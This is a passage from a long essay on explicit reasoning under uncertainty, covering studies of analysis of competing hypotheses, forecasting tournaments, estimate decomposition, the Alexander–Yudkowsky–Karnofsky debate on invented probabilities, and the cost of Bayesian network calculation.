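The fifth step is a sensitivity analysis. The fourth is more questionable because it leaves out base rates. In the mammogram example, the positive result counts against the woman being healthy, and nothing counts against her having cancer. An analyst who followed the rule would therefore conclude that she has cancer, although her chance of having it is only 7.8%.

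*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half were randomly assigned to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it. All the analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts were given 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and told what share of each tribe each fact applied to. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the third tribe the highest probability, 46%.

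| | ACH group | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each fact was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Did a sensitivity analysis | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The denominators vary because some answers did not contain enough information to judge. The ACH group did more of what the course had taught, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither scored far above the 25% expected from guessing.

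The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. The ACH group paid more attention to which facts could distinguish the tribes. But in both groups, nearly everyone considered all four hypotheses and most people weighed evidence both for and against them. Just five of the 25 ACH analysts followed the rule of counting only evidence against a hypothesis. The experiment therefore tests ACH as analysts use it after a short course, and a group that followed every step might have done better or worse.

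ACH also made the analysts less consistent. Only one of the 25 who used it applied the same scoring rule to every fact, compared with four of the nine other analysts for whom Dhami and colleagues could check this. Across both groups, four of the five people who scored consistently chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who scored inconsistently. These numbers are very small, but they fit the earlier finding that formulas do better partly because they treat every case alike.

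The experiment compared two ways of reasoning on paper rather than explicit reasoning with intuition, and the analysts given a prescribed method did no better. Dhami and colleagues asked the other analysts to consider every hypothesis, say which facts were most informative and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Fourteen of the 25 drew an ACH-style table without being told to.

Other tests have found no benefit from ACH either. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave and found the ACH group slightly less accurate. The researchers cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts, which didn't require the analysts to reason any differently. Evidence in real intelligence work is often unreliable, so Karvetski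 and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying quality. Those who used ACH gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of people who used no technique.

The few encouraging results come from very small studies. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among those with no experience of analysis. It did not do so among experienced analysts, who showed less bias to begin with.

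Supporters of ACH can still argue that it makes analysis easier to check, whether or not it improves accuracy. Dhami and colleagues mention a test, with 20 students, of a version of ACH that also asks users to write out the argument behind each judgement. The students stated their assumptions more explicitly and reasoned in a more repeatable way with this version than with ordinary ACH, but the test did not show that their conclusions were more accurate. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes, though some still left key assumptions unclear. The analysts who used the techniques may simply have been more careful or had more time.

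Even the gain in openness exists only if the written steps led to the conclusion. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached a conclusion that their own table did not support. A supervisor who checked one of those nine tables for errors would not have been checking the analyst's actual reasons.

### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence on training comes from a forecasting competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams recruited volunteers to answer 100 to 150 questions a year about future world events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

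The organisers used the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so is twice as large as the version in Recht's argument. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for certainty in the wrong answer. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. Each forecast stood until the person changed it, and the final score was the average of the daily scores while the question was open.

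*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's success to training, teamwork, the selection of the best forecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts. Popular accounts often don't distinguish between these factors, but only training bears directly on whether people can learn to reason better by following stated principles.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, and in the first year it offered two courses. The probability course taught people to look for a class of similar past events, start from how often they happened, average independent estimates, use statistical models where they exist, and watch for common biases. The other course taught people to imagine best and worst cases and to explore and challenge several assumptions, much as intelligence agencies already did. *Psychological Strategies for Winning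 a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) credits the probability course with improving accuracy. The project merged the two courses from the second year, so the later results can't isolate the effect of the advice about assumptions.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones over all four years. The course took less than an hour, and the gain was modest. For example, a forecaster who always gives the correct answer a probability of 61% scores about 0.30, and would have to raise that probability to about 63% to improve the score by 10%.

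Chang and colleagues analysed only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, and the volunteers chose which questions to answer. If the course affected who kept answering questions, the two groups may have stopped being comparable. The course also taught many things at once, and Chang and colleagues say future research should find out which parts worked.

Teamwork made a difference of similar size. Teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. Team members shared information and discussed their reasons, so the benefit may come partly from criticizing each other's assumptions and partly from having more facts.

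The effect of practice is harder to assess. Chang and colleagues found that people who practised more were more accurate, whether or not they had taken the course. But participants chose how much to practise, and those who forecast often may be more interested in the news. Similarly, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that good forecasters tended to be more open-minded, take longer over their forecasts and update them more often, but someone who copied these habits might not get the same results.

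Each year, the project placed the top 2% of its forecasters, called superforecasters, in elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that they kept doing well instead of slipping back towards the average, which shows their success was not just luck. But they combined unusual ability with training, practice and excellent team-mates, so their record is weak evidence of what an ordinary person would gain by writing down assumptions.

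### Better explanations and better forecasts

Many of the volunteers also wrote short explanations of their forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used an AI language model to score 55,463 of these for 60 features, such as appeals to past frequencies or signs of extreme confidence. To see what training had changed, they compared 214 forecasters randomly assigned to training with 199 assigned to none, all new to their season.

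Training lengthened the explanations from an average of 29 words to 42.5. Even after allowing for length, trained forecasters used more facts, data and statistical reasoning, as the course had taught them to. But their forecasts were hardly more accurate. On a scale where zero is the average for everyone answering the same questions, the trained group scored −0.12 and the untrained group −0.13. In the second season alone, trained forecasters appeared to do better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

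This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the sample was smaller and left out forecasters returning from a previous season. But it does show that training can make reasoning look more like the textbook without a matching gain in accuracy. The course would have seemed a clear success if judged by its graduates' explanations.

People are also poor judges of such explanations. Karvetski and colleagues examined how participants in the tournament rated the quality of each other's explanations. The ratings correlated strongly with length (.62), though length had almost no relation to whether an individual forecast was accurate. The ratings' correlation with accuracy was only .07, compared with .23 for the AI-based scores on the same forecasts.

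The AI scores were most useful for spotting bad forecasts. Accuracy rose sharply with the score among the lowest-scoring third of explanations, but hardly changed above that. Forecasters with low scores tended to oversimplify or to give a probability that did not match their own argument. So a written explanation can help a reader identify weak forecasters, even if it is little help in choosing between two competent ones.

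### Breaking an estimate into parts

Books on forecasting often recommend splitting an unfamiliar quantity into more familiar ones, guessing each, and combining the guesses, a method many people associate with the physicist Enrico Fermi. Fewer than 1% of the explanations that Karvetski and colleagues studied used it.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, recorded a group of Argentines estimating the number of steps inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires. The group guessed that it was about 70 metres tall, or about 20 storeys, which at 10 steps per storey gave 200 steps. Someone objected that 15 per storey was more likely, which gave 300, and the group settled on 250. The true number is 206, so the objection made the answer worse. Another group that only compared its members' guesses also settled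 on 250.

Each part of such an estimate is an assumption that someone can challenge. But errors in the parts multiply:

estimate / truth = (first part / its true value) × (second part / its true value)

When an estimate is the product of two parts, guessing both at twice their true values makes it four times too high, but the errors cancel out if one guess is twice the true value and the other is half. Breaking up the problem therefore helps when a direct guess might be wrong by a factor of ten but people know the parts to within a factor of two. If a direct guess is usually within 50% of the truth, an estimate built from the same parts will often do worse. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors, which would occur if someone overestimated everything about a building because it looks imposing.

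A 1975 study concluded that breaking a problem into parts usually helps. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed earlier results and reported new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. Breaking up the problem improved accuracy for very large, highly uncertain quantities but often reduced it for other quantities.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested the method in 60 groups of four people, who discussed each question in a chatroom for up to five minutes. They randomly assigned half of the groups to split the problem into smaller estimates, and the other half to share their initial guesses and combine them. The groups that split the problem made modestly smaller errors (by about a quarter of a standard deviation). Their answers were better than 73% of their members' initial guesses, compared with 63% in the other groups.

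This is good evidence that splitting up a problem is better than pooling guesses. It doesn't show that splitting is better than free discussion, because no group could discuss the question freely. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also discarded answers far from the typical one, which could hide some of the very large errors that multiplication sometimes produces.

In a further experiment, researchers told all 160 participants to split the problem, with half working in groups and half alone. Those in groups made smaller errors. They also wrote things like "too much" or "better" far more often, which suggests that they were correcting each other's intermediate guesses. People working alone also improved on their first answers, but they had spent longer on the question, and no comparison group spent the same time thinking about it without splitting it. The experiment therefore doesn't show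 whether splitting a problem helps a person who works alone.

These experiments concern quantities with known values. Forecasters often use the same method to estimate the chance of an event, by multiplying the chances of the steps it requires. Suppose a treaty needs five steps, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance if the earlier ones succeed. The treaty's chance is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If the true chance of each step is 90%, the treaty's chance is 59%, so an error of 10 percentage points at each step almost halves the estimate.

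There is little direct evidence on how well breaking a question into subquestions works. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), AI systems researched three to five subquestions for each of 500 forecasting questions. They did this in October 2025, two days after researching the main questions, so newer information could explain part of any improvement. A person can guard against compounding errors by also estimating the answer to the main question directly. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one of them depends on an assumption that needs another look.

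## Is an invented number better than a gut feeling?

The Argentines who estimated the steps inside the obelisk had to guess most of their figures, and people who estimate the chance of an unusual event often have to guess all of them. Some writers think such guesses are still worth putting into a calculation. Others call this false precision, because the result looks more exact than the evidence justifies. Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky both admire Bayes' rule but have argued opposite sides.

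### Alexander's case for rough arithmetic

In 2013 Alexander described a student at a reasoning workshop whose teacher asked how likely a computer was to break down in a given month. The student refused to answer because any number would be made up. Alexander thought that even a made-up 5% carries information, since computers seldom break down in any given month. If the true figure were 20%, a guess of 5% would usually be closer than a number picked at random between 0 and 100%.

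This shows only that a rough guess is better than no opinion, and people who refuse to give a number usually do have an opinion. Alexander also makes the stronger claim that arithmetic on rough guesses often beats intuition. He returns to the mammogram problem and imagines a doctor who can't remember how common breast cancer is. Alexander argues that if the doctor's guess is within a factor of ten of the true rate, putting it into Bayes' rule will give a more accurate answer than gut feeling.

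His claim holds for the figures in that problem. If the test's two error rates stay the same, guessing that 0.25% of the women have cancer gives an answer of about 2%, guessing 4% gives about 26%, and guessing 10% gives about 48%. All three answers are closer to the correct 7.8% than the intuitive 80% is. Measured in percentage points, any guess below about 32% improves on intuition. Very low guesses look worse when the error is measured as a ratio. A doctor who guesses that one woman in 10,000 has cancer gets 0.08%, which is more than 90 times too low, and might tell a woman with a positive result not to worry.

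The doctor in this example has to invent only one number, because the error rates come from research. Suppose the doctor also guesses that 2% of healthy women test positive, when the true figure is 9.6%. With the right base rate, this mistake raises the answer from 7.8% to about 29%. With a guessed base rate of 10%, the answer becomes 82%, which is no better than intuition.

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American primary care practitioners to estimate the chance of disease before and after a test in four ordinary cases. They did not ask anyone to apply Bayes' rule here, but we can use their figures to work out what it would have given. The odds of disease after a positive test are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more often the test is positive in sick people than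 in healthy people. Morgan and colleagues put that multiplier at between 13 and 33 for mammograms. The typical practitioner guessed that a 45-year-old woman without symptoms had a 5% chance of breast cancer, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 13 and by 33 gives 13 to 19 and 33 to 19, so her probability of cancer after a positive mammogram would be 41% to 63%.

| Disease and test | Guess before the test | Gut answer after a positive result | Bayes' rule applied to the guess | Research evidence |
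|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 95% | 91% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 50% | 41–63% | 3–9% |
| Poor blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% | 70% | 18–23% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% | 80% | 69% | 0–8% |

Arithmetic would have helped greatly in the heart case and slightly with pneumonia and urinary infections. It would not have helped after a positive mammogram, because the practitioners' guess of 5% was about 20 times too high, well outside Alexander's factor of ten. But it would have helped after a negative one, when the typical practitioner left the chance of cancer at 5%, whereas Bayes' rule would have lowered it to between 0.3% and 1.2%.

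These calculations use typical answers rather than each practitioner's own pair of guesses, and they assume the practitioner knows how strong each test is. The guesses seem to be poor in other countries too. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), 414 doctors in Istanbul overestimated the chance of disease in all six cases they considered, both before and after testing.

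### How bad is the intuition?

Alexander also cited studies in which intuition was off by far more than a made-up number probably would be. Several of these studies are now disputed.

One was about hungry judges, who supposedly punish criminals several times more severely just before lunch. The original study was about parole. In 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards, the share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, and recovered after a meal break. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge unaffected by hunger. Granting parole took about seven minutes on average and refusing it about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to finish each session with refusals. The simulation produced a drop of similar size. Critics had also reported that prisoners without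 lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. *Beware the lure of narratives* (2022) concludes that nobody should rely on the study in debates about the law.

Another was a survey in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames such results on badly designed surveys and points to more than 30 tests that used separate groups of people. He also rechecked a famous claim that Toronto residents would pay "only slightly" more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, and found that the original graph showed a difference of about 50%. William Desvousges, who had led the bird study, defended the surveys' critics in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012). The paper points out that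 the usual test shows only whether people will pay more for a larger benefit, not whether they will pay enough more. It found that most studies don't allow anyone to judge whether the increase is large enough.

Alexander also mentioned that people will work harder to help one poor child than fifty. When researchers repeated a related experiment with 1,835 Americans, participants were no more generous to one sick child than to a group of eight. Equal generosity could still mean that people ignore numbers, but it could also be reasonable, because curing the one child cost as much as curing all eight.

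Alexander's mammogram argument doesn't depend on these studies, but they were his evidence that intuition is often wrong by a factor of a hundred. Without them, it is harder to say how inaccurate an invented number can be before intuition does better.

### "Numbers should come from numbers"

Yudkowsky had argued the other side five years earlier, in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008). He thinks that the laws of probability apply to every judgement, but that people often do better without calculating. A baseball player who calculated the probability of the ball landing in each spot would probably miss it. The brain has its own ways of handling uncertainty, and turning a feeling into a number may lose some of the information in it. Inconsistent probabilities leave a person open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but Yudkowsky thinks avoiding this matters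 less than doing the task well.

His rule is that "numbers should come from numbers". If someone has a vague feeling that an event is unlikely and calls it "one in a thousand", we have no reason to expect such events to happen one time in a thousand. He would use a figure with any real numerical basis, however, so he and Alexander would agree about a doctor who has looked up the base rate but disagree about one who has to make it up.

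Yudkowsky's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start operating. Physicists had published papers showing that it could not destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophes put the chance of a mistake in the physicists' theory, model or calculations at 1 in 1,000 or more. If there was a mistake, the chance that the collider would destroy the world was, in the speaker's view, also at least 1 in 1,000. Multiplied together, these guesses give a chance of at least 1 in a million. With about 6.7 billion people alive at the time, that means at least 6,700 expected deaths, which sounds like a strong reason not to switch the collider on. But if each guess had been 1 in 100,000, the expected number of deaths would have been less than one, and the speaker gave no reason to prefer one pair of guesses to the other.

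Yudkowsky agrees that the papers might be wrong and that nobody knows what would happen if they were, but he objects to the figures because they give a shaky argument "an undue air of authority". They also make it seem that another physics paper could lower the risk enough to proceed, when the same doubt would apply to any paper. He would rather debate the general rule that physicists must not run an experiment until they are absolutely certain it is safe. He thinks people who consider that rule will remember more past cases and notice more of its consequences.

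Yudkowsky admits that his feelings are inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider does. Yet he doubts that he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He leaves the conflict unresolved because he sees no point in adjusting one belief to match another unless this makes him more accurate. He noticed the conflict only by trying to put numbers on his feelings, which he grants is one benefit of doing so.

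### Do numbers mislead people?

National security professionals often avoid numbers for fear of sounding too sure. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry about undue authority in survey experiments with such professionals. Contrary to critics' fears, decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who received verbal ones.

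Producing numbers was more harmful than receiving them. When the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly those whose judgement was worst to begin with. Training may reduce the problem. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved the estimates of 1,894 national security officials.

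Words can mislead too. In 1961 America's military chiefs privately thought that a planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, but their report to President Kennedy gave it "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. The 30% was as much a judgement as the phrase was, but Kennedy could not have mistaken it for favourable odds.

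### What happens when forecasts are rounded

If numbers based on judgement were falsely precise, rounding them would not make them less accurate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 questions about world events. The researchers scored them before and after rounding.

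The researchers chose the rounding to imitate how intelligence analysts express uncertainty in words. Phrases such as "we judge that" mean only that something is more likely than not, so the researchers turned every forecast above 50% into 75% and every forecast below it into 25%. They also rounded forecasts to three levels, to match "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and to seven, to match a scale of verbal probabilities from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows how much each rounding increased the average error.

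| Forecasters | Seven levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their errors were already tiny. If someone gives an event a 98% chance and it happens, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 75% raises this to 0.0625, over 150 times as much. On a typical question, rounding to seven equal levels increased the superforecasters' error by about 10%.

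Ordinary forecasters lost very little accuracy when limited to seven levels, so seven well-defined words could convey most of what they knew. American intelligence agencies use a version with narrower categories at the extremes, which reduced accuracy by only 0.7% for forecasters as a whole and by 6.1% for superforecasters. The serious losses come from phrases as vague as "we judge that". Anyone who says "likely" and explains that it means 55% to 80% avoids most of that loss without seeming to be exact.

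Still, the results count against a strict reading of Yudkowsky's rule. Many of these forecasts came from people weighing up news reports, and few had a formula behind them, yet coarser numbers would have lost information. Once Friedman, Baker and colleagues allowed for overall accuracy, training and teamwork predicted how finely people could usefully divide the scale, but education, numeracy and thinking style did not.

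There was one exception, for small probabilities, which matter most in the collider argument. When the researchers rounded all forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, forecasters as a whole scored 0.5% better on the typical question, or 7.5% better under a rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Superforecasters scored worse. So most people's distinctions among very small probabilities seem to have been falsely precise, even on questions about the next few months. A guess of 1 in 1,000 requires a much finer distinction than any of these.

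The study compares exact numbers with rounded ones. Everyone in it started from a number, so it does not show how people would have done if they had never used numbers. The forecasters were volunteers who made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. None of the questions ran for several years.

The tournament questions also had a track record, so researchers could check the forecasters' calibration. Nobody can do this for predictions about the end of the world. But the line between questions with and without a record is not sharp. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention that some people argue every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it is depends on which other events we compare it with. Someone could count how often published physics calculations turn out to contain errors, which would give the speaker's first figure a numerical basis. No comparable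 set of cases exists for the second figure, the chance that a mistake in the papers would mean the end of the world, so the product of the two figures is no better founded than the second.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, and regularly has to compare options that have little in common. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he describes two ways to do this. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each step, and accepts the model's conclusion. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several angles, works out which option each angle favours, and limits the weight given to any uncertain angle.

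Suppose charity A vaccinates children and charity B does research that might one day help people to settle in space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduces each estimate to account for doubts. In Karnofsky's example, the estimate for A falls by 50% twice, which leaves a quarter of it. The estimate for B falls by 95% for speculative figures, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer A, and 95% because charities like A have a better record, which leaves one part in 8,000. B still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, and it could easily be that high if it includes all the people who might ever live in space.

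A cluster thinker may do the same sums, count the result as one point in B's favour, and still choose A because the calculation for A is more reliable, A seems better run, experts prefer it, and similar charities have done well. Both people have calculated expected values and considered the same facts, but the sequence thinker lets one huge, uncertain number outweigh everything else.

### One bad link

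Karnofsky's first argument for cluster thinking is that a single mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. His example comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who supported cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson listed ten things that would all have to be true for cryonics to be worthwhile, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%.

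If each step has a 65% chance, the chance that all ten hold is

0.65¹⁰ = 0.013, or about 1.3%.

On that figure, cryonics is a good bet for someone who values being revived at more than about 75 times the cost. Now suppose that nine of the guesses are right, but the chance of the remaining step is really 1 in 100,000:

0.65⁹ × 0.00001 = 0.0000002, or about 1 in 5 million.

The first answer was about 65,000 times too high, although the person had judged nine of the ten steps perfectly. Leaving out a necessary step with a chance of 1 in 100,000 would make the answer 100,000 times too high.

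Errors in the steps' chances can also make the answer too high by a larger factor than they can make it too low. If a step given a 65% chance were actually certain, the answer would rise by about half, and if all ten steps were certain, it would rise only about 75-fold. But a single step that is much less likely than stated can lower the answer by any amount. Someone who makes such a list is therefore more likely to badly overestimate the result than to badly underestimate it, provided that the list describes the only way to succeed. If there are other ways, leaving them out makes the answer too low.

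Karnofsky adds that good forecasting systems usually combine several models. If one model disagreed with the rest by a factor of ten billion, a programmer would suspect a bug. He also imagines a drunk person who has reasoned that jumping from a height is a very good idea. That person could discount the conclusion to allow for being drunk, but would have to decide how much with the same impaired judgement, and would be safer following a firm rule against doing anything strange.

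These are reasonable analogies, but they don't test whether cluster thinkers make better decisions. Cluster thinking also limits the influence of surprising conclusions that are true, a drawback Karnofsky acknowledges. He was slow to accept that donations do more good in poor countries than in rich ones, because the argument looked to him like a naive chain of logic, but it turned out to be well researched.

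### Why Karnofsky still wants more sequence thinking

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions but believes the world has a greater shortage of sequence thinking. One reason is that other people can examine a chain of steps and say which one they reject. A cluster thinker may base a view on dozens of half-remembered experiences but, when asked for a reason, mention only one, which may not convince anyone. He thinks GiveWell's estimates of cost per life saved have probably been more useful for raising new questions and clarifying its staff's views than for ranking charities.

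Sequence thinking also lets people follow an argument to an unusual conclusion without deferring to conventional opinion. Karnofsky thinks most new ideas produced this way are flawed, but that some contain an important insight that other people can test and improve. He has also noticed that sequence thinkers often ask naive questions about a new subject but come to understand it more deeply, while cluster thinkers start with sensible views and improve less.

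Karnofsky is less sure that inventing numbers protects people from bias, as Alexander hoped. Alexander thought that people would find it harder to excuse their own side if they had to put a number on the suffering a war causes before knowing which party's president had started it. This works only if they commit to the number in advance. Otherwise, Karnofsky observes, someone who has to guess several important figures can often reach whatever conclusion they want. They are also still relying on intuition. Someone choosing a charity, for example, might have to guess the value of settling in space, which may be harder to judge than which charity to support.

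### Learning the game first

All these arguments assume that the person knows roughly what could happen. A poker player who knows the deck can work out that five random cards will all be the same suit (a flush) about once in 500 deals, and can adjust this estimate as other players bet. Someone who has never heard of card games could also invent probabilities, but would do better to ask what the cards are for, because they don't yet have the list of possibilities that Savage's theory of small worlds takes as given.

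An ideal reasoner would already have considered every possibility, so would never have to choose between listing possibilities and assigning probabilities to them. People have limited time, and refining a probability leaves less of it for finding out whether the question makes sense. Advice to imitate the ideal reasoner therefore doesn't settle what a beginner should do first. In the collider argument, "the theory is wrong" covers countless unknown theories, and the speaker gave a figure for what would follow without describing any of them.

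In practice, people can't always tell whether they know the game. Trying to estimate a number sometimes helps them find out. If two people try to estimate the chance that a new law "will be a disaster", they will soon discover that they haven't agreed on what would count as one.

Karnofsky makes this the first step of the method in a later essay, *Bayesian Mindset* (2021). A person turns an opinion into something observable, gives it a probability, and then puts a value on each outcome. For example, a traveller can buy a $10 insurance policy that would refund a $500 air fare, and thinks there is a 1% chance of needing it. The policy is worth 1% of $500, or $5, so the traveller should not buy it.

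To find a probability where there are no data, he imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. He would not pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, and would not sell one for $20. His probability is therefore between 20% and 80%, and he takes 50% as a starting point. A fair coin also has a 50% chance of landing heads, but reading about coins is unlikely to change that figure, while an afternoon's research might change the estimate about cars a lot. A bare "50%" doesn't show this difference, but adding the range takes only a few words and removes most of the false precision.

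Karnofsky is enthusiastic about the method and says it has made him slower to rule out other people's views. He also warns about "modesty probabilities". People who have learned not to be overconfident give an outlandish event a 1% chance "just because who knows", and then someone multiplies that 1% by enormous stakes. The collider calculation has this form. The method can also lead people to neglect knowledge that is hard to express as a prediction, such as an experienced manager's feeling that giving an employee two bosses will somehow go wrong. He says the method has "little evidence behind it and a thin track record".

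### Using calculation and intuition together

Most people in this dispute accept some compromise, and the simplest is sensitivity analysis. In the insurance example, the traveller should buy the policy if the chance of needing it is above 2%. It is often easier to judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold than to estimate the probability itself. A traveller who is sure the chance is below 2% doesn't need an exact figure, but if she guessed 1% and would not be surprised by 3%, the calculation can't settle the matter.

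Sensitivity analysis can miss the combined effect of errors. In the mammogram example, guessing a base rate of 10% gave an answer of 48%, and guessing that 2% of healthy women test positive gave 29%. A doctor who varied one figure at a time would conclude that cancer was less likely than not, but both mistakes together gave 82%. The analysis also varies only the numbers written down, so it will not reveal a missing step in a chain like Hanson's. It is useful for the collider, where it shows that plausible changes to the guesses move the expected deaths from thousands to less than one. The figures therefore give no reason either to stop the project or to proceed.

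Weighing several models together offers some protection against a missing step in one of them, since another model may not depend on that step. But people have to decide how to combine the models. Suppose one model puts the chance that cryonics will work at 1.3% and another puts it at 1 in 5 million. Their ordinary average is about 0.7%, so the sceptical model does little more than halve the optimistic estimate. Multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root instead gives about 1 in 20,000, which is more than a hundred times lower. Neither method is obviously right. Cluster thinking avoids the problem by limiting each model's influence on the decision, but those limits are a matter of judgement, which critics will find harder to check than a formula. Several models from the same person may also share the same mistake.

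A third proposal is to calculate first and then decide by intuition, with the result in view. Alexander recommends something like this because he expects arithmetic and intuition to fail in different ways. Intuition will stop most people from giving all their money to a cult that promises them an infinite reward, while arithmetic may help them notice that one option would save thousands more lives than another. GiveWell similarly makes detailed estimates before reaching a broader judgement. Kahneman's army interviewers offer some support for the idea, since their closed-eyes judgements were useful once they had rated the six traits, though those ratings rested on answers to factual questions. Numbers that come from the same hunch as the final decision add less, and the experiments with security professionals suggest that such numbers could make a poor judge more confident.

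Whether a person should overrule a calculation depends partly on where its figures come from. When they come from counted cases, research on formulas and experts suggests that overruling the result usually does harm. If the figures are guesses, the result is no more reliable than the guesses, and a strong feeling that it is wrong is a good reason to look for a missing step. A person can also write down an intuitive answer before calculating, then investigate if the two disagree. On questions whose answers eventually become known, comparing both with the correct answers can show over time which to trust.

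## When is explicit calculation worth its cost?

Many decisions don't justify the time it takes to write down an intuitive answer, calculate another and investigate the difference. The mammogram calculation takes a minute, but the work can grow very quickly as a problem gains more variables. No known method can solve every probability problem in a reasonable time, even approximately. People therefore have to decide how much thought to give a decision, which itself takes thought.

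### How calculation grows

Suppose a doctor wants to consider 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether she has a fever, a cough or a particular disease. The facts can combine in 2³⁰ ways, so a table with the probability of every combination needs more than a billion numbers. Writing down one number a second would take 34 years, and no hospital has seen enough patients to estimate them all.

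Independence assumptions shrink the table. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow to each variable from those that directly influence it, known as its parents. Once the parents' values are known, earlier causes further up the diagram make no difference to the variable. The probability of any combination is then a product of small pieces:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

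If one of the 30 facts is a disease and the other 29 are symptoms that depend only on the disease, the doctor needs only 59 numbers. One is the base rate of the disease, and the other 58 are the rates of each symptom among people with and without it. Even if every fact depended directly on three others, 240 numbers would be enough.

Every missing arrow is an assumption that can be wrong. Suppose two radiologists read the same mammogram and both call it positive. A doctor who uses the usual error rates and treats the two reports as independent will calculate a 41% chance of cancer. But if the second radiologist always agrees with the first, the second report adds no information, and the chance is still 7.8%, as it was after the first report.

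### Why some networks are hard

A Bayesian network with few numbers can still be hard to use. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks, or calculating the probability of some variables given the values of others, is NP-hard. A method that solved every such problem quickly could also quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

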